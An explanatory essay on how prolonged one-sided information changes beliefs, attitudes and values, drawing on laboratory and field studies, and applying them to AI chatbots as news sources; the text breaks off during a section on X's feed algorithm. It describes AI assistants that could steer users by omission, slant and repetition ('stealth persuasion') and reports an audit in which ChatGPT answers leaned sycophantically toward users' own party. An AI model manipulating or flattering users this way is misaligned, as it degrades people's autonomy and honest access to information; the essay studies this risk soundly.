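# How Sustained One-Sided Information Changes Beliefs and Values, and What This Means for AI Persuasion

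## What one-sided exposure is and how a change of mind is measured

One-sided exposure is receiving mainly information that favours one position, whether or not that information is true. Researchers have studied it in broadcasting, schools and close communities, and more recently in conversations with AI chatbots. Suppose a woman asks the same AI assistant about the news every morning. Everything it tells her is true, but it reports the hiring figures when employers hire and some other story when prices rise. Over a year, nearly every fact she hears favours the governing party. It is an empirical question how far her opinions would move in that time, whether her values would move with them, and whether she would know why.

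*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), audited real accounts and found a far milder tilt. Just before the 2026 midterms, 160 American ChatGPT users put election questions through their own accounts, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes on and sometimes off. With memory on, the answers leaned toward the user's own party by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote contained an outright recommendation, and sources and tone hardly differed. The lean seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. These figures are preliminary, and the tilt was toward what each user already thought, which resembles sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. The potential audience is large but hard to count, because surveys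 that CITP cites put the share of US adults who have used AI for election information anywhere from 8% to 40%, depending on the question.

### Beliefs, attitudes, core values and identities

A belief is what a person takes to be true, for instance that unemployment fell last year. An attitude is how much she favours or opposes a policy, a person or a thing. A core value is a general and usually stable standard she uses to judge many cases, such as the importance of security or of independence. Her identity, as used here, is the group or party she considers herself part of.

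A belief can change substantially while a related attitude stays much the same. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) repeated an experiment by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White in which people saw one of two graphs of American income inequality. One graph had a vertical axis from 0 to 100, which made the rise look small, and the other zoomed in to make it look dramatic. Belief that inequality had grown was about 25 percentage points higher among people who saw the zoomed graph, but their views on whether the economic system is fair barely differed from those of the other group.

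An attitude can change without any new fact. For example, a man who has always known what a bypass would cost may start to support it once lorries begin waking his baby. Identity can also change alone, as when a party member resigns over a scandal and stops identifying with the party but still favours every policy in its manifesto. It is harder to imagine a core value changing alone, because values influence so much else, but a burglary might lead someone to put security above independence in her work and family life while her politics stay the same for the time being.

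In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), the psychologist Shalom Schwartz gives the standard account of how values differ from attitudes. Attitudes usually concern specific actions, objects or situations, whereas a value such as honesty applies at work, in sport, in politics and among friends. People use values as standards for judging particular cases, and they rank them by importance. Almost any decision serves some values at the expense of others, so people's choices depend on this ranking. On this account, a change in values is a change in the ranking, and it should show up in many unrelated choices.

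### Omission, slant, repetition and falsehood

Suppose that employers added 20,000 jobs last month while prices rose 6% over the year. An assistant that reports the jobs and leaves out the prices misleads by omission. It slants the answer if it includes both figures but opens with the jobs and puts the prices in a subordinate clause near the end. It uses repetition if it reports the same jobs figure every morning for two weeks with nothing new added. It states a falsehood if it says that employers added 200,000 jobs.

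A fact-checker who checks each sentence separately will catch only falsehoods. The inequality graphs were slanted, though every point on them could have been accurate. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) includes the remark that accurate arguments "can still mislead by omission". Omission works best on people who show selection neglect, meaning they treat the evidence they see as if nobody had chosen it. The woman would presumably discount her news if she knew that a party press office had picked it, but she has no such warning about the assistant.

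### Persuasion and manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation skips that process by deceiving people or, on most philosophical accounts, by bypassing their judgement in some other way. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "persuasion" to cover both manipulation and "rational persuasion", which is roughly what Simon calls persuasion.

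They define a manipulative AI output as one that is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, and that is likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. A rationally persuasive output is just as likely to change minds, but does so through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Neither definition requires anyone to establish what the system intended, which helps because a chatbot's intentions, if it has any, are hard to determine.

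El-Sayed and colleagues also separate process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation damages a person's autonomy through the process, even when the outcome is good for her. They hold that rational persuasion does no process harm but can still lead to a bad outcome. For example, someone may follow good advice to give a child a nutritious meal without any way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

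Each true fact the woman receives is a relevant reason that she can inspect and reject, but she can't inspect the facts that never reached her. El-Sayed and colleagues classify "cherry-picking" as an alteration of the choice environment, alongside default options and framing. They give this group an intermediate risk of harm, below deception and above personalisation, because every speaker has to select and arrange information. Selection becomes manipulative, they argue, when it exploits biases to hide, or distract from, what matters most. They admit that the whole distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", because a fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame the client about his body in the same session.

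Whether one-sided information is manipulative seems to depend on whether the listener knows that someone is selecting it. A defence lawyer gives the jury a one-sided set of true facts, and nobody calls this manipulation, because the jury knows whose lawyer she is and will also hear from the prosecution. The same speech could reasonably be called manipulation if it were presented as a neutral summary of the trial. It is therefore useful to distinguish overt persuasion, a conversation in which the AI visibly argues for one position, from stealth persuasion, in which the AI includes arguments for one position during ordinary use without disclosing that it is doing so. Stealth persuasion may well count as manipulation, despite its name.

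Influence is not always harmful. Someone who learns how a tax works may have good reason to change her mind about it. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) looked for a standard for judging influence that does not depend on which direction of change the evaluator prefers. They chose the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, debates in small groups and questions competing experts. They had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six AI models and found that the resulting opinion changes on 65 policy proposals correlated positively with the changes in earlier deliberative polls. This is mildly reassuring about those models as discussion partners, though Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar changes can come about in different ways. Their approach suggests that the effect of one-sided exposure could usefully be measured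 by how far a person's opinions end up from where they would have been after a balanced hearing.

### Three claims in one worry

The worry about the woman and her assistant combines three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false:

1. Small effects accumulate, so that a year of slight nudges moves her much further than one nudge does.
2. The effects reach her core values and her identity, and do not stop at beliefs and attitudes about particular matters.
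3. She does not notice.

El-Sayed and colleagues assert a version of the first and third together when they write that long interactions allow persuasion in "small and sometimes unnoticeable increments". They give this as a reason for concern but do not measure it. They are more doubtful about depth, and suggest that minds are particularly hard to change when core beliefs are involved.

Testing whether effects accumulate requires evidence from repeated exposure, with measurements at several dates. Testing how deep they go requires questions about values and identity as well as the topic of the messages. A person may notice that the answers lean to one side, that her own view has moved, or that the answers moved it. Researchers can ask people what they noticed and compare their replies with the measured changes. In the *DeliberationBench* experiment, 44% of those who discussed policy said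 that the chat had changed their views. People may be unable to report reliably on their values. Schwartz (2022) holds that values rarely influence everyday decisions consciously, and that people become aware of them mainly when two values they cherish conflict.

### How to read a result

A change between two surveys is weak evidence that the exposure caused it, because people's answers drift for many reasons. Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions on a typical question were more spread out after the AI conversations than before, and the increase was statistically significant on its own. A quarter of the participants were a control group, which did not get the exposure under study and talked to the chatbot about travel instead. Compared with this group, the increase was no longer significant.

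In a hypothetical study, researchers give 800 people a news assistant for four weeks. They randomly assign 400 of them to a version that reports mainly facts in favour of a new railway line, and the other 400 to an ordinary version. Everyone rates the railway from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for).

| Average rating (invented) | Before | After four weeks | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
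| One-sided assistant | 50 | 58 | 55 |
| Ordinary assistant (control) | 50 | 53 | 53 |
| Treatment effect | | 5 | 2 |

Scores rose by 8 points, to 58, among people with the one-sided assistant. They also rose by 3 points, to 53, in the control group, perhaps because the old trains broke down that month. The treatment effect is the difference in outcome between people chosen by lottery to receive the exposure and people who were not chosen, which here is 58 − 53 = 5 points.

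Dividing this 5-point effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much answers vary within a group, lets us compare it with results from a study that used a seven-point scale. If the SD here is 25 points, the effect is 5 / 25 = 0.20 SD.

An average shift of 5 points on the scale may mean that everyone moved by 5 points or that one person in ten moved by 50, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. The share of people above the midpoint is a separate figure. It might be 63% in one group and 55% in the other, a difference of 8 percentage points. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports effects in both standard deviations (SD) and percentage points. One overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, equivalent to 21 percentage points on a two-option policy question, while eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved them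 by 0.034 SD, or 1 percentage point. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), "percentage points" means points on a scale of agreement. Simon likens an average shift of about 10 such points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

The 5 points are an estimate from 800 people, and another 800 would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures this variation, is 25 × √(1/400 + 1/400), or about 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, here from 1.5 to 8.5. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the result. It is also wide, extending 0.14 SD either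 side of the estimate, and an experiment of this size and simple design could not distinguish an effect of 0.03 SD from none. When a study reports "no effect", readers therefore need to know the width of the interval, because a wide one leaves open the possibility of a substantial effect.

Persistence is the share of the immediate effect still present at a later survey. In the invented study it is 2 / 5, or 40%, but the later effect has an interval of about −1.5 to 5.5, so the true persistence could be zero. Hackenburg and colleagues found persistence of between 36% and 42% a month after single conversations with an AI. Persistence matters for accumulation because an effect that disappears overnight can't add to the next day's.

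### Why one changed answer is weak evidence of a changed value

Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer people's values from their opinions, because several values may lie behind any one opinion. If the railway experiment had led people who used to reject public spending on transport to support it, that would not by itself show that they had come to value the common good over private thrift. Similarly, a person who picks free speech as the most important goal for her country may be tolerant and open-minded, or she may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. Answers also depend on the wording of the question and on current circumstances. One well-known set of survey questions classes people as "materialist" partly by whether they choose "fighting rising prices" as a national goal. Replacing that option with "creating more jobs" substantially raises the number of materialists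 when unemployment is high and substantially lowers it when inflation is high.

Coppock and Green tested how far a change in one opinion spreads. They had about 7,700 people, in three samples, read one of four newspaper opinion pieces or none. The pieces attacked government waste and meddling, each in a different field, such as railways or veterans' health care. If a piece had worked by lowering readers' general faith in government, their opinions in the other three fields should have shifted too. The pieces moved opinion on their own subjects by an average of 0.22 to 0.42 SD, depending on the sample, and some of this effect remained a month later. The average shifts on the other subjects were between −0.02 and 0.01 SD. Only 9 of the 144 tests on those other subjects were statistically significant, compared with about 7 expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for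 the number of tests. The *Errata on Coppock and Green (2022)* gives a corrected average spillover of −1.7% of the direct effect, with an interval from −8% to 6%.

Persuasion on one issue does sometimes spill over to another. Coppock and Green cite an experiment by Broockman and Kalla in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also shifted opinions on gay rights. A year of one-sided news is also a much stronger exposure than a single article, and it would repeat the same general lesson across many subjects. But this breadth would make the result harder to interpret, because changed opinions on ten issues may be ten separate changes of attitude. To detect a changed value, researchers would need to include issues that the exposure never touched, or ask about values directly, as Schwartz does in a questionnaire where people rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives.

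## Theory and laboratory tests of how one-sided information adds up

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new fact multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the fact is if the claim is true than if it is false:

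odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the woman with the news assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that the government's economic policy is working. Her odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Suppose good economic news comes out on 60% of days if the policy is working and on 50% of days if it is not. One day's good news then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, which is weak evidence. It raises her odds to 0.30 and her belief to 23%. Ten independent facts of this strength multiply her odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, which raises them to 1.55 and her belief to about 61%. After thirty such facts, she would be 98% sure.

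### Selection neglect

That calculation is right if the assistant reports each day's news, good or bad. If it reports only good news, a listener who knows this can infer that the news was bad on any day without a report. Bad news has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so she should multiply her odds by 0.8 for each of those days.

| Ten favourable facts heard, and... | Correct belief |
|---|---|
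| no days of silence | 61% |
| 2 days of silence | 50% |
| 6 days of silence | 29% |
| 10 days of silence | 14% |

About eight silent days cancel the ten favourable facts, and after ten silent days she should doubt the policy more than she did at the start. If she doesn't know how many days the assistant had to choose from, but thinks it could have found ten favourable facts in any case, she learns nothing from hearing them and should stay at 20%. A listener with selection neglect reaches 61% in every case. Her error also grows with exposure, since each further favourable fact multiplies her odds by 1.2 and nothing lowers them.

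*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people make this mistake even when they know the selection rule. In a laboratory at the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average accurately. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, and added numbers from the other side only if fewer than three agreed with the guess. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting. Anyone who guessed "above" could therefore work out that each missing number was 50, 70 or 90, which average 70.

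In one round, four numbers were visible (150, 110, 150 and 110) and two were missing. The visible numbers average 130, but the average is 110 if each missing number is counted as 70. A control group of 38 people saw those 70s on the screen, and their median estimate was 110. The 74 people who had to account for the missing numbers themselves gave a median estimate of 120. Enke put the answers from all eight rounds on a scale where 0 is the correct inference and 1 is complete neglect of the missing numbers. On this scale, the two groups differed by 0.4 to 0.6.

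Few people consistently made the partial correction that an estimate of 120 suggests. In this and two similar versions of the task, about half of the participants followed a recognisable strategy, and 87% of those either ignored the missing numbers entirely or allowed for them exactly. If people read the news in the same way, a modest average effect of one-sided coverage could come from averaging one group whose beliefs hardly change with another that takes everything at face value.

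The missing numbers apparently never came to mind. The sums were not the main obstacle, since almost 80% of participants could give the expected average of numbers that all lay above 100, or all below, when Enke asked them directly. People also ignored the missing numbers about as often when the computer chose at random what to reveal, which left no slant to correct. A hint on the screen to pay attention to the missing numbers cut average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Simpler arithmetic reduced neglect by 0.2 to 0.3, presumably because it left people more attention for what was absent. People who had already completed six rounds with feedback on the right answers neglected the missing numbers as much as anyone else. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants who saw two other people's estimates mostly kept their own.

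In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) also found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from the outcomes of others' investments. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated.

The woman is in some ways in a worse position than Enke's Bonn participants. Nobody has told her the selection rule, and she cannot count the days on which her assistant left out bad news. But she also gets information from buying groceries and talking to her neighbours, while the participants had only the screen.

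### What a sender can do with a rational listener

A listener without selection neglect can still be influenced. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked what a sender can achieve when the listener applies Bayes' rule perfectly and knows that the sender chose her information to serve his own interests. In their example, a prosecutor who wants convictions tries to persuade a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but he must by law report the full result.

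If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits all 100 defendants, because each is more likely to be innocent than guilty. If his investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. The judge knows that an incriminating result has an even chance of being right, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and reasons correctly.

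Her average belief is still the 30% she started with, since she ends at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in 40. Bayes' rule requires the average to stay the same, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that it sets no other limit, so the sender can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the starting belief. A rational listener can therefore never expect her information to move her in a particular direction. If the woman could foresee that a year with her assistant would take her from 20% to 61%, she should believe 61% today. When many listeners drift the same way on many questions regardless of the truth, at least some of them must be misjudging how their information reaches them.

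The sender gains because actions can change while the average belief stays the same. If the woman votes for the governing party whenever she thinks its policy is at least 50% likely to be working, a well-designed flow of information could bring 40 of every 100 people like her to exactly 50% and the other 60 to zero. Without it, none of them would vote for the party. A study that recorded only the average belief would show no effect, although 40% of the votes had changed. In general, a sender can benefit when the listener would not do what the sender wants by default and a slight change in her belief would not change her choice.

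These results depend on the listener knowing how the sender gathers information, and on the sender being unable to hide the outcome. Kamenica's (2019) review of the field, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, discusses where this is realistic. American prosecutors must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused, and employers know how strictly a school grades its pupils. An assistant with an undisclosed editorial policy meets neither condition. If its user trusts it and does not know the policy, her average belief can move as well, so the rise from 20% to 61% becomes possible again.

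### Persuasion bias

The ten facts in the first calculation were independent. Suppose instead that all ten morning reports trace back to one statistical release. The woman should count it once and stop at 23%. If she treats every report as new, she gets to 61% again. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition persuasion bias. In their model, when a whole group has this bias, each person's influence on the group depends on how well connected she is, as well as on how accurate her information is.

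Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, tested the prediction on groups of four people. Each member received a private, imprecise clue about an unknown number, and all clues were equally reliable. Over 16 rounds, the members sent each other estimates along fixed one-way links, which everyone could see on a diagram. The best group answer gives each clue a weight of 25%. Someone with persuasion bias averages her own last estimate with those she hears each round and does not account for her sources having listened to one another.

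| Member | Listens to | Weight of this member's clue if nobody double-counts | Predicted with persuasion bias | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 38% | 36% |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 25% | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 4 | 25% | 19% | 22% |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 25% | 36% | 34% |

Member 1 has the most influence because all the others listen to her. Member 4 has nearly as much, although only two people listen to him, because one of them is member 1. The measured weights, from 64 participants, fit the prediction well, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of equal weights. Estimates drew closer together over the rounds, but no group reached complete agreement. In a ring where everyone had the same number of links, averaging did little harm because it exaggerated every clue equally.

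In contrast, the earlier *Influential listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012) used a different network and found that people who listened to many others also gained influence, perhaps because the group took them to be well informed. Brandts and colleagues repeated the experiment on that network with 76 new participants and measured influence weights of 46%, 3%, 21% and 29%. Persuasion bias predicted 42%, 10%, 16% and 32%, while the original experiment found 27%, 20%, 22% and 31%. The evidence therefore favours persuasion bias, or simple double-counting, though the two laboratories got different results from the same network.

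A sender can deliberately exploit people's tendency to treat related sources as independent. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin model an owner of several news outlets whose readers judge each outlet's reliability correctly but do not realise that the outlets coordinate. The owner does best by making the outlets' bad news coincide and keeping their good news from coinciding. Someone who checks one chatbot's answer against another's could be in the same position as these readers if both chatbots summarise the same wire story.

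### The illusory truth effect

Repetition can also persuade people who have no reason to think they are receiving new evidence. In 1977, Lynn Hasher and colleagues first reported the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems truer because people have encountered it before. Their participants judged plausible statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later paper on the effect, reports that they judged a mix of repeated and new statements two and four weeks later. Ratings of the repeated statements rose from session to session, as much for the false statements as for the true ones.

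The usual explanation is fluency. A familiar sentence is easier to process, and people have learned to take ease as a sign of truth. An easy-to-read typeface has a similar effect, even without repetition.

A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by an average of 0.53 SD. Many of the older papers reported too little data to recompute this figure, but *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026) now brings together reusable data from 59 studies with 12,249 participants. Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, review evidence that repetition increases belief not only in obscure facts but also in fake headlines, conspiracy theories and claims that contradict what people already know.

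Most experiments repeated a statement at most three times, so their results are of little use for judging an assistant that people use every day. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) tested up to 27 repetitions. All the statements were true but little known, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy. In a session of about an hour, participants rated how interesting each statement was. A week later, they rated the truth of old and new statements from 1 to 6. The average truth ratings in the second of two experiments, which had 57 participants, were as follows.

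| Earlier showings | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth rating (1 to 6) | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

The first showing added 0.62 points. The next eight together added 0.52, and the last eighteen added 0.09, which was too little to distinguish from chance. The pattern was similar in the first experiment, which had up to nine showings and 51 people. A logarithmic curve, whose gains shrink without reaching zero, fitted the ratings better than a straight line. Only about a third of those who signed up remained in the final samples, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but it flattened sharply early on in both experiments.

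Repeating a message verbatim therefore has most of its effect early. In the calculation with Bayes' rule, however, the tenth independent fact multiplies the odds by as much as the first. This suggests that a sender with many new, true, favourable facts is more likely to shift people's beliefs over a year than one who repeats a slogan.

Obvious repetition can also backfire. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Thomas Koch and Thomas Zerback in which participants read a newspaper interview that stated up to seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. The repetition in itself made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less, which made the claim less believable. A meta-analysis of advertising studies found that attitudes improve for about ten exposures and then decline. Repetition spread across an AI's ordinary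 answers on different days would be harder to notice than seven mentions in one interview, so it might not backfire in this way.

### Whether warnings help

Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, conclude that a warning makes people more sceptical when they first read a statement and reduces how much truer it seems after repetition. The timing seems to matter, because attending to accuracy at first reading also helps. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found that repeated advertising claims seemed truer to people who had read them casually, but not to people who had concentrated on whether they were accurate. This held whether participants had seen little or much advertising.

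Discrediting the source achieves less. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which the effect survived an explicit statement that the source was unreliable, and others in which it survived labels marking headlines as false. They also cite a study in which fact-checking while reading protected people, at least when they knew enough to check. Readers of hiring figures seldom know enough, and fact-checking doesn't catch omissions. The hint in Enke's experiment addresses omissions more directly, because it directed people to what was missing.

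Navarrete and colleagues also found that unfamiliar statements seemed more credible when placed among blatantly true statements than among blatantly false ones. This happened whether or not people had seen the unfamiliar statements before, and with or without a warning. If the result carries over to conversation, an assistant's many correct answers about recipes and train times would lend some credibility to what it says about the economy.

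### Accumulation and decay

None of these findings gives the size of the effect after a year, because people also forget, hear other things and drift back towards their earlier views. A simple model puts gain and loss together. Let the shift be the number of points by which exposure has moved someone's attitude on a 100-point scale. Each week she keeps a fraction r of the existing shift and receives a new push of e points:

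next week's shift = r × this week's shift + e

The shift stops growing at e / (1 − r), where the amount lost each week equals the amount added. If each week adds one point, the shift levels off at 1 / 0.2 = 5 points when r is 0.8, and at 1 / 0.05 = 20 points when r is 0.95.

| Shift from a one-point weekly push | After 1 week | After 8 weeks | After 52 weeks | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5 |
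| r = 0.95 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 18.6 | 20 |

The results after eight weeks differ by only 2.5 points, while the ceilings differ by a factor of four. Researchers may therefore have trouble telling a harmless process from a serious one in an eight-week experiment, unless they keep measuring after the exposure ends. Four weeks after the last push, 41% of the shift would remain if r were 0.8, and 81% if it were 0.95. In the model, whatever the size of the push, the effect after a year of exposure is 1.2 times the effect after eight weeks if r is 0.8, 2.8 times if r is 0.95, and at most 6.5 times, when there is no decay.

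Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a single AI conversation remained a month later. If the effect fades at a steady rate, this corresponds to a weekly r of about 0.8. Alternatively, perhaps 60% of each push disappears within days and the other 40% is permanent. A survey after one month would give the same result, but a year of weekly one-point pushes would then produce a shift of about 21 points, and further pushes would keep adding to it without limit. Only surveys at several later dates can distinguish these cases.

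The illusory truth experiments don't help much in estimating r. Hassan and Barber note that the effect appears whether minutes, weeks or months separate the repetitions. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, which analyses how quickly people reach their judgements, found that the effects of repetition diminished as the delay grew. Both findings are consistent with an effect that fades slowly, but neither gives a weekly rate for political attitudes.

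The weekly push may also change as the listener's opinion moves. It may shrink as she runs out of new arguments to hear, or as only the harder part of her opinion remains to be moved. It may grow because someone who has moved a little towards one side starts to choose that side's sources. For example, a social media user might follow new accounts that a feed has shown her, and keep receiving their posts after the feed changes. The model can include both effects by changing the weekly push by f points for every point already gained, where f is negative if the push shrinks and positive if it grows. The ceiling then becomes e / (1 − r − f).

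| Ceiling for an initial push of one point | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant push (f = 0) | 5 | 20 |
| Diminishing returns (f = −0.05) | 4 | 10 |
| Feedback (f = 0.03) | 5.9 | 50 |

Slight feedback barely raises the ceiling when people forget quickly, but more than doubles it when they forget slowly. If f is as large as 1 − r, there is no ceiling, and the shift grows until it reaches the end of the scale. These values of f are illustrative, and nobody has measured f for a news assistant.

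Laboratory evidence suggests that feedback could be positive or negative. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) found in four preregistered experiments that repetition also makes the source more credible. A more trusted source presumably gets more attention, which would make f positive. Koch and Zerback's suspicious readers trusted the source less, and a reader who trusts a newspaper less may well cancel her subscription, which would make f negative. The sign may depend on whether the reader notices the repetition.

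### Why these results do not settle the question of values

Models of rational persuasion treat preferences as fixed. Kamenica distinguishes three ways to influence what people do: changing their incentives, making an action easier, and giving them information. Bayesian persuasion concerns only information. The judge wants just verdicts throughout, and the prosecutor succeeds by changing the judge's beliefs about the defendant. Similarly, the woman might change her vote because she now believes that the policy works, while caring as much as before about prosperity, security and independence. Bayes' rule also requires a likelihood ratio, and there is no agreed ratio for the proposition that security matters more than independence.

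One result from DeMarzo and colleagues looks more like a change in values. In their model, when people exchange opinions on many issues and double-count what they hear, their opinions end up along a single left–right line, so that a person's view on one issue predicts her views on the rest. Repeated averaging of separate opinions alone produces this pattern, though observers might mistake it for a conversion to a new outlook.

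These experiments tell us little about values, because participants had little personal stake in the answers, such as whether an average was 110 in Enke's study or how long a giraffe's pregnancy lasts. One-sided information would probably have less effect on the political views of someone who has voted for one party for thirty years, has friends who vote the same way and has counterarguments ready. Participants also could not switch to another source or stop paying attention without giving up their fee, so the experiments could not measure those choices, which produce feedback.

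Some laboratory results suggest that repetition affects more than factual beliefs. Hassan and Barber list statements of opinion among the materials that show the illusory truth effect, and Udry and Barber report that repetition makes an unethical act seem less unethical. The second finding concerns a moral judgement, which is a reason not to assume that repetition affects only beliefs about trivia. But it is a judgement of one particular act, and a changed value would affect judgements of other acts too.

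## Field experiments that changed what people watched or read for weeks

In these field experiments, researchers changed what people watched or read in their daily lives, usually by paying a randomly chosen group to do something different. Most took place in the United States around elections or other heated political events, when people already held strong views and heard about politics from many other sources.

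### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative television network, to watch its rival CNN. They published the experiment in 2025 as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. They described the recruitment in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and hardly any CNN. They invited these households to take paid surveys, and asked people to pick up to seven prime-time hours a week when they would watch CNN for money. They assigned people to groups by lottery only after this step, so both groups consisted of people who were willing to watch CNN for money.

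Of the 763 participants, 304 were in the treatment group, which earned $15 an hour for watching CNN over four weeks. The other 459 were not paid to watch anything. According to the preprint, as quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, 92% of the sample called themselves Republicans, the average age was 54, and people watched about 14 hours of Fox a week. Broockman and Kalla checked compliance with surprise quizzes about the CNN programmes, and viewers answered an average of 12.4 of the 15 questions correctly. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, puts their CNN viewing at 5.8 hours a week, or about 23 hours in all.

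The two researchers wanted to study partisan coverage filtering, their term for an outlet reporting or omitting information depending on whether it helps the outlet's side. During the experiment, CNN spent 21,244 words on Trump's failures to protect Americans from COVID-19, while Fox spent 2,086. CNN spent 10,251 words on the severity of the disease, and Fox spent 709. CNN also filtered its coverage. In CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), Kalla estimates that Fox gave about fifteen times as much coverage as CNN did to the Abraham Accords, in which the Trump administration helped Israel and Arab states normalise relations.

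Broockman and Kalla surveyed everyone three days after the payments ended. The table combines results from Picot, CJR and Mediaite's *What Happens To Fox News Viewers When They Are Paid*.

| Kind of outcome | Statement or measure | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | If Biden wins, Black Lives Matter activists will shoot many more police | −13 points |
| Belief | Biden's supporters are happy when police officers get shot | −10 points |
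| Belief | Other countries have handled COVID-19 better | +6 points |
| Importance | Containing violent protesters matters more than the coronavirus | −11 points |
| Attitude | Support for voting by mail | +7 points |
| Attitude | Warmth towards Trump | −3 points |
| Attitude | Race, climate change and policing | Little or no change |
| Identity | Party identification | No change |

Beliefs about current events moved by up to 13 points, warmth towards Trump by 3, and party identification didn't move. The difference between beliefs and attitudes was clearest on policing, where many viewers stopped expecting a wave of attacks on officers but kept about the same attitudes to policing. Broockman and Kalla also found no effect on how people voted that November.

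Lempinen sums this up as a change in opinions but not in values. That may be right, but attitudes to race, climate change and policing are only a rough measure of core values.

The CNN viewers also agreed less than the control group, by 0.20 SD, that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad. This fits the laboratory finding that people rarely think about information they haven't been given. People who had watched Fox for 14 hours a week became more aware of its omissions after another network showed them some of the missing stories. They did not come to like CNN or trust Biden more, which makes it less likely that they were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

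In late November, two months after the payments stopped, 727 of the original participants answered another survey. Lempinen reports that they had gone back almost completely to their old viewing habits and opinions. Broockman and Kalla's explanation is that a favourite network "replenishes" its viewers' partisan beliefs. If they are right, the effect faded partly because Fox gave these viewers fresh arguments every evening, and not only because they forgot. The experiment therefore probably overstates how fast an effect would fade in someone whose main source kept leaning the same way.

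### Switching X's algorithm on and off

On the social network X, formerly Twitter, a change in the sources people see can last beyond the experiment that caused it. In 2023, users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, also added posts from other accounts, moved some posts up and hid others. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds for an average of seven weeks in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. They paid each person $2.50 for sticking to the assigned feed and completing the final survey.

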